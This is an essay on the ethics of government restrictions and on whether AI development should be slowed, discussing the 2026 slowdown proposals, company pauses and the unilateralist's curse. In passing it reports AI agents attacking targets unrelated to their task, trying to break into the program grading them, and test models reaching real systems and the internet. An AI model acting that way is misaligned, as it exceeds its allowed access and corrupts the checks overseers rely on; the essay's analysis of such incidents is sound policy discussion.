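Suppose that causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life, and that a trip to buy milk will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000. The balance is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, which the benefit of having milk can't outweigh. Saving a child couldn't outweigh it either, because the child's life would have even more long-term effects.

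MacAskill and Mogensen treat the conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge the pair of principles behind it. They defend the argument against several objections. They argue that effects too unlikely to foresee can still matter, because someone who ignored a small risk that pressing a button would kill one person ought to think again after learning that the same small risk applied to a million people. People can also be responsible for harm that passes through other people's choices, since it seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator even if another dealer would make the sale. Nor does a tangled causal chain remove responsibility, since pressing a button on a mysterious machine that somehow kills a man in the front row is still killing him.

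Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, offers another reply, proposing that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when, judged beforehand, the act doesn't raise anyone's risk. A trip to the shop doesn't foreseeably make any particular person more likely to die in 2150, so on this view the problem disappears. MacAskill and Mogensen had already argued against a similar idea with the example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this will save more patients on board. Buying it could lower everyone's risk, yet they think a town may not do so. The example is less decisive than they suggest, because ordinary ambulances also kill a few pedestrians while rushing to hospital, and towns buy them anyway.

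Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the special prohibition covers only harm that people intend or use as a means. The driver does neither. But the jeep driver doesn't intend to kill the person on the path either, so with this restriction the doctrine can't explain the case it was supposed to explain.

The forum essay *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* may have the best reply. A driver who cuts off a bank robber in traffic delays the robbery by a few minutes and changes how it goes, but hasn't harmed the bank's customers. In the same way, a child would have been born that day anyway, with roughly the same chances of doing good and harm. The essay also argues that if most lives contain far more good than bad, the benefits of causing someone's birth may outweigh the harms even when harms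 count double.

MacAskill and Mogensen think people can escape the problem by devoting their lives to the long-run future, where the possible benefits are large enough to compete with the harms. The forum essay objects that prolonging humanity's future also raises the chance of a future full of suffering, so by their own reasoning this work should be forbidden too.

Under the argument, a government could not pause AI, fund AI research or build a road. A prohibition on causing harm is usable only if it is limited to harms that someone can foresee and connect to particular people or groups. Even that narrower prohibition would cover restricting chips or withdrawing a model, because the losses to suppliers, users and many patients can be foreseen and connected to those groups.

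### A certain cost for an uncertain benefit

The cost to third parties is often nearly certain, while the benefit is uncertain. MacAskill and Mogensen here follow the philosopher Seth Lazar, who scores each possible outcome, giving extra weight to causing harm, and then averages the scores by probability, so a benefit counts in proportion to its chance of happening.

Suppose a measure imposes a certain cost of 30 units on third parties and may produce a benefit of 100 units. If it fails, it either has no further effect or backfires and does another 30 units of harm. The table shows how likely success has to be for the measure to be worth adopting.

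| | Failure does nothing more | Failure does 30 more units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counts the same as benefit | 30% | 46% |
| Harm the government causes counts double | 60% | 75% |

Uncertainty weakens the justification, and doubt about whether the measure would help or harm weakens it most. But a very large benefit can make up for a low chance of success. If success were worth 1,000 units, a 6 percent chance would be enough in the lower left cell.

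Quarantine is a counterexample to the view that averaging is too lenient and that a government should need solid evidence before it hurts anyone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments confined arriving travellers for up to two weeks, although most of them weren't infected. Few people think officials needed proof that a traveller was infected. Courts do follow a stricter rule in criminal cases, since no judge would imprison someone who is 20 percent likely to be guilty. Quarantine is different partly because it isn't a punishment, and partly because officials knew how it worked. They could doubt whether a particular traveller was infected without doubting that isolation reduces the spread of a virus. Officials don't yet have that kind of knowledge about a pause on AI.

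### Risks that nobody accepted

Leaving AI unregulated also harms people who didn't choose the risk. The companies that OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026 had no more say in it than a Malaysian operator has in American export law. If a company is creating the danger, a government that stops it is protecting people from harm by someone else, and many defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would give that a high priority.

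Suppose a bystander in Foot's jeep case blocks the path, so the driver can't run over the person on it to reach the five people on the beach, who drown. Most people would not say the bystander killed the five, since the driver had no right to take that route. If AI development seriously endangers people who haven't agreed to it, a government that blocks it is like the bystander, and the patients who might have had a cure sooner are like the five. Their loss is terrible, but the developers weren't entitled to give them that cure by endangering others without their consent.

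If nobody is on the path, though, a bystander who blocks the jeep has stopped a rescue, which is about as bad as harming the five directly. So both sides still have to judge how dangerous AI is. A government that restricts AI on weak evidence risks giving up benefits to prevent a danger that doesn't exist, and one that waits for proof risks allowing harm it could have prevented. The comparison also covers only people who would have benefited from the dangerous activity. Someone who loses a job because a control accidentally caught harmless chips has a stronger complaint.

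### Conditions that courts and governments already use

Governments often impose burdens on innocent people, and they have developed conditions for doing so. Courts in Europe ask whether a measure is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, can achieve it, goes no further than necessary, and doesn't do more harm than the aim justifies. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everybody's communications for at least six months. The court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but objected that the directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no connection to any crime. A rule that tracked every advanced chip to find a few thousand smuggled ones might face the same criticism.

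A related condition is that the government choose the least harmful measure that works. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked New York's pandemic limits of 10 or 25 people at religious services. The majority said the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building, which would have kept people apart without shutting almost everyone out of a large church. The June order against Anthropic's models would do badly on this test, because a narrower order, with time to check users' nationality, could have spared most of the people who lost access. The condition only helps when a milder measure would work about as well, and people often disagree about whether it would.

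Consultation can find costs that officials have missed. After public comments, BIS covered fewer goods in its 2007 rule on China's military than it had first proposed. OMB raised its recommended discount rate from 1.7 to 2 percent after comments on the 2023 circular, although it kept the income weights that many commenters disliked. But American law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult before a rule takes effect, and BIS often asks for comments afterwards. This can be justified, since advance notice gives buyers time to stockpile. Foreign users and small firms are much less likely to comment than large companies with lawyers.

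Compensation does the most to justify imposing these costs, because the winners actually make the payment that Kaldor and Hicks only imagined. If the winners in the first example pay the losers 30, they still keep 70 and nobody is worse off, so it no longer matters how much weight the losers' money deserves. Compensation also means that if a measure fails, the people who hoped to gain from it bear the cost of the attempt instead of third parties.

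Governments tend to compensate the people whose losses are easiest to see. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, officials had millions of farm animals killed, many of them healthy, and paid farmers more than £1 billion for them. Rural hotels and other tourist businesses also lost billions of pounds because the countryside was largely closed to visitors, but they got only limited help. They were in much the same position as a chip maker's suppliers.

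Nobody can predict which people a routine vaccine will injure. Since 1988 the United States has used a small tax on vaccines to compensate those people. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that theories like Frick's can't explain why they are owed compensation, since the risk was acceptable when they took it. Most people think they are owed it, which is a reason to consider outcomes as well as the odds beforehand.

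A similar levy on the companies that gain most from a chip control, or on the computing power that a deployment limit still allows, could fund compensation for workers and small suppliers. Compensating foreigners would be much harder, because few legislatures would vote for it, and compensating patients would be hardest. Nobody can prove which patients a delayed treatment would have saved, and those who died can't receive the money. For patients, the only real remedy is an exemption that lets medical work continue during the restriction.

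## Should AI development be slowed now, and who should decide?

Exemptions and compensation make a restriction easier to justify, but they don't settle whether a government should slow AI development at all. That became an active political question in the summer of 2026, when many of the people who build AI systems began asking for ways to slow development.

### Four proposals in seven weeks

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They didn't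 ask any company to slow down yet. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. In its endorsement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

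In August, Senator Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause AI development at once, according to *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), a critical commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. He cited the incidents in which models being tested got into other organisations' systems, and a Stanford team's use of AI to make new viruses. His bill to ban superintelligence followed in September.

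In a 4 September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei published his essay eight days later. He had previously called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable because he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to do the same. He now wants a slowdown for two reasons. First, he says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI does more of the work of building the next AI. Second, he cites the OpenAI incident in July, in which he says a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that graded them. He thinks every leading company should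 act as if the July incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others have had milder ones.

He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says researchers can learn an almost endless amount about what goes wrong from today's models.

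This is a good argument about laboratory research, but governments could also have used the time to work out how to inspect data centres or to agree on what would trigger a slowdown. Amodei and the other signers found such tools missing three years later.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors who work alongside their staff in this way. Anthropic has committed to this step alone, and wants governments to require it of other companies.
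2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law may forbid rivals to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

| | What it asks for now | Who would decide | What would end the slowdown |
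|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement | Tools for a possible slowdown | Governments, with US support | (No slowdown yet) |
| Sanders's bill | A pause | Congress, then a new regulator | The regulator's safety rules |
| State lawmakers | A shared pacing framework | The companies | Safety work overtaking capabilities |
| Amodei's plan | Slower progress and outside evaluators | Companies first, then governments | Evaluators confirming that each model has adequate safeguards |

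### How companies and governments responded

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he also said companies needn't wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan and promoted his own proposal for an industry standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, called the large companies' request to coordinate "a cartel by any other name".

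President Trump rejected a slowdown. He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and argued that winning the competition with China would help with the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call broadcast at a technology conference, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

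Chinese reactions were also hostile, according to second-hand reports. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Xi called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. At a summit in New Delhi around the same time, Xi called for more international cooperation, open-source AI and a global pact on AI governance, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*.

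Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI. That may reassure Washington, but a Chinese official could fairly conclude that the plan would keep China behind.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In August, OpenAI had already announced a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This seems to be the pause that The Indian Express describes as a halt of just over two weeks in training GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the model's launch to strengthen its safeguards and released it to a limited group at first.

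The second, broader pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company says it now trains these models without live internet access, has its strongest models test the barriers continually, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. It must also review a model before staff can use it and again before release.

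There is no public figure for what either pause cost. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. The pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, so even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, they would have used up only a small part of a lead of several months.

These pauses support a point made by David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company can halt for a few weeks to fix a specific fault, but it is much less likely to stay halted for the year or two that Amodei has in mind while its competitors continue.

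### Are the stakes lopsided?

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues that the stakes of overregulating AI are tiny compared with those of underregulating it. Slowing AI unnecessarily would delay some benefits, but people may lose everything if a government fails to slow AI that turns out to be deadly. On this view, a government should slow AI even if it doubts the danger.

Suppose a slowdown does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000. The net effect then depends almost entirely on how the slowdown changes the chance of catastrophe.

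| Change in the chance of catastrophe | Net effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Falls by 1 percentage point | +9 |
| Falls by 0.1 points | 0 |
| No change | −1 |
| Rises by 0.1 points | −2 |
| Rises by 1 point | −11 |

The first two rows show why the argument is powerful. Someone who thinks AI is probably safe should still support a slowdown if they think it would make a catastrophe even slightly less likely. But the high stakes also make a slowdown much more harmful if it raises the chance of a catastrophe, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. The argument is therefore a good reply to people who think AI is probably safe, but not to people who think a slowdown would backfire.

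Whether a "minuscule" reduction in extinction risk would justify a delay also depends on how much advanced AI would improve medicine. On the most generous assumption, advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by one year would then mean that the 0.8 percent of people who die each year would die when they could have been saved. To save as many people alive today as it let die, the delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, which isn't a tiny amount. People who expect slower medical progress, or who count future generations, would accept a much smaller reduction.

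Supporters of an early pause add that nobody can stop AI at exactly the right time. Governments need time to negotiate, and if they wait until a system is plainly dangerous, it may be too late. Supporters also expect a first pause to make a second one easier. Sceptics point to the pandemic, after which many people became less willing to accept restrictions. The June order against Anthropic's models showed that a government can cut off access overnight, but it stopped only the use of two models and left developers free to build new ones. An agreement with China would take far longer.

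### Would China overtake the United States?

The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. His argument depends on two factual claims, that China would continue developing AI and that the American lead is short.

The best estimate is that American companies lead Chinese companies by about seven months on average. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies at full speed, the gap would close by half a month each month and disappear after 14 months. By then the slowdown would have delayed the most advanced systems by seven months. A complete stop would close the gap sooner but cause the same seven-month delay. In general, a country that slows down can't delay the most advanced systems by more than its lead unless its rivals slow down too.

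Rivals might slow down involuntarily, because they learn from American models and have fewer chips, so a pause could last somewhat longer than the lead, as in the model discussed earlier. Even so, Amodei's "extra year or two" is at or beyond the limit of what the United States could achieve alone. It probably requires Chinese agreement or a longer lead, so his third step matters more to the plan than its place at the end suggests. Johnson's objection is much stronger against an open-ended moratorium than against a slowdown of a few months.

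### Defenders, cures and a pause that never ends

Londoño similarly argues that a pause would let criminals catch up with defenders, who need the best models to stay ahead because attackers can make up for weaker AI with more labour. This would happen if the models that attackers use kept improving during the pause, as freely downloadable ones from countries outside the agreement might. The best of those are only months behind the best closed models, so attackers and defenders might soon have equally good tools. If everyone worldwide kept to the pause, the gap between their tools would stay the same.

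He also thinks the incidents at Anthropic and Meta were human errors. The testers had accidentally left the models connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models treated the real systems they found there as part of the exercise. He finds the OpenAI case more worrying but would use it to design better tests rather than stop development. That is sensible advice, but five weeks later OpenAI paused for a second time after another model gained internet access. At least one company apparently needed to stop work to apply the lessons.

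Londoño's argument about cures depends on whether the cures need models that don't exist yet. He points out that the Stanford viruses attack bacteria, including some that had become resistant to a natural virus, so they may lead to new treatments. But the researchers made them with existing AI, which a pause in training more powerful general systems would not take away. Most of his other examples, such as finding potholes and advising farmers, also use current AI. His objection is stronger against a pause on all AI development, or if the largest gains come from systems a few generations ahead, as Amodei himself seems to expect.

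Whether a slowdown would end depends on how the law defines its end. Under Sanders's bill, the pause would last until a new regulator had set safety rules, so a regulator that never finished them could prolong it for years, as happened with Japan's reactors. Pacing development model by model avoids a single restart date, but evaluators could still keep demanding more tests. An expiry date would reduce this risk in both cases.

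### Who gains from a slowdown?

Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning that he is trying to shape the rules to favour established companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

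Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same suspicion. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. The same rule can't both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competition, and which it would do depends on its terms. A cap on the rate of progress that applied equally to everyone would protect the leaders, because nobody could overtake them. A cap that applied only to the most advanced systems would reduce the leaders' advantage by letting smaller companies catch up.

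Some steps of Amodei's plan also serve Anthropic's interests more than others. Admitting evaluators would reduce the company's secrecy and give it no power over its rivals. Permission to coordinate with those rivals could be very valuable to it, and competition law exists partly to protect customers from such agreements. A government could avoid this problem by hearing from smaller companies and customers and then setting the limit itself, instead of letting the largest companies negotiate one in private.

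A company's lobbying may be better evidence than an essay. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, calls it similar to the main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. He had supported the July statement, so he had no obvious reason to make Anthropic look bad.

Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang says AI companies exaggerate the dangers to sell security products, but he runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if development slowed. Gomez competes with the companies he calls a cartel. Sacks also noted that companies could be liable for enormous damages if their models enabled a serious cyberattack. He meant this as a criticism of their motives, but it suggests that they privately consider such an attack possible.

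### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone wanted only the common good, it would matter who decides. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which several people can each take an action that affects everybody. If each person judges the action separately, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting that a few "could do little harm", and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

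Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1. Five actors each estimate its value, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. An actor mistakes the action for a good one if the error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9 percent of the time. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.841⁵, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one of them acts is 58 percent.

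The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a measure has a true value of +1 and each of five actors can block it, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will wrongly block it. A majority vote is much more reliable in both cases, because several actors have to be mistaken to produce the wrong result.

| Number of actors | Harmful action goes ahead if anyone can take it | Good measure fails if anyone can block it | Either mistake under majority vote |
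|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 0.7% |

These figures assume that the actors make independent mistakes. AI companies read much of the same research and hire from one another, so their mistakes probably overlap. This would lower the figures in the first two columns and make a majority vote less reliable. Self-interest increases the risk. If each of the five companies also expected a private gain of 1 from the harmful action, each would take it half the time, and the chance that at least one did would be 97 percent.

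### Companies and countries acting alone

Both versions of the problem work against a slowdown. Any leading company can build a dangerous system without the others' consent, and any of them can spoil an agreement to slow down by refusing to join. If five companies each held a veto, a harmful slowdown would happen only if all five misjudged it, a chance of about 1 in 10,000. So the present arrangement is very good at preventing harmful slowdowns, but it also tends to block beneficial ones.

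The unilateralist's curse differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison in Axios's headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone agrees that it would be better if all slowed down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do. The remedy is enforcement, such as evaluators who can confirm that a rival has slowed. In the unilateralist's curse, people honestly disagree about whether slowing down is good, so they need a way to combine their judgments. The AI dispute involves both problems. Evaluators could also help with the curse by sharing their findings, which would give the companies fewer reasons to disagree.

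The unilateralist's curse mostly doesn't apply when a company slows its own work. A company that admits evaluators or stops training for two weeks bears most of the cost itself and can reverse the decision, so it doesn't need anyone else's approval.

A government that restricts the whole world's access to chips or models is more like Thomas Austin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such an actor should be if the true values of possible actions average zero and typically vary as much as the errors in the estimates. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to about 1. The United States alone can withdraw many AI products from other countries, but several countries control important parts of the chip industry. Each of those countries should therefore want better evidence for a worldwide restriction than if it alone could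 impose one.

### Who gets a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They can do this by sharing their evidence, adjusting their estimates to allow for being the most optimistic, or deferring to an existing institution or a majority vote.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good, as Oskar Schindler did when he saved Jews from the Nazis and Harriet Tubman did when she led enslaved people to freedom. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. It might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking secret documents about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes of independent action better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged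 such action too much for other reasons. The objection seems right about whistleblowers such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly criticised the industry. It is weaker for systems that could do irreversible damage, since nobody can learn from the failures and try again.

A simple way to avoid the unilateralist's curse is to let one person decide, even if that person is chosen arbitrarily, such as by height. Trump took a similar position when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the example with five actors, a single unbiased decision-maker makes the mistake 15.9 percent of the time. That is much lower than the 58 percent when any of the five can act alone, but five times the rate under a majority vote. A single person's biases also go uncorrected.

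Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would have this flaw, because people who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build mostly don't run companies that build it. The state lawmakers' proposal that the companies agree on their own framework could therefore produce too little caution, even if all the companies acted in good faith.

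The alternative is to include the people whom the decision affects. Within one country, a legislature comes closest, and several members of Congress want binding rules, including Gottheimer (2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*). But American voters would also be deciding for foreign patients, users and suppliers, who can't vote in American elections. No international body can hold a vote that binds the United States and China, so each can in effect veto a worldwide slowdown. Even if both judged a proposed slowdown honestly, with errors like those in the example, at least one would block a good proposal 29 percent of the time.
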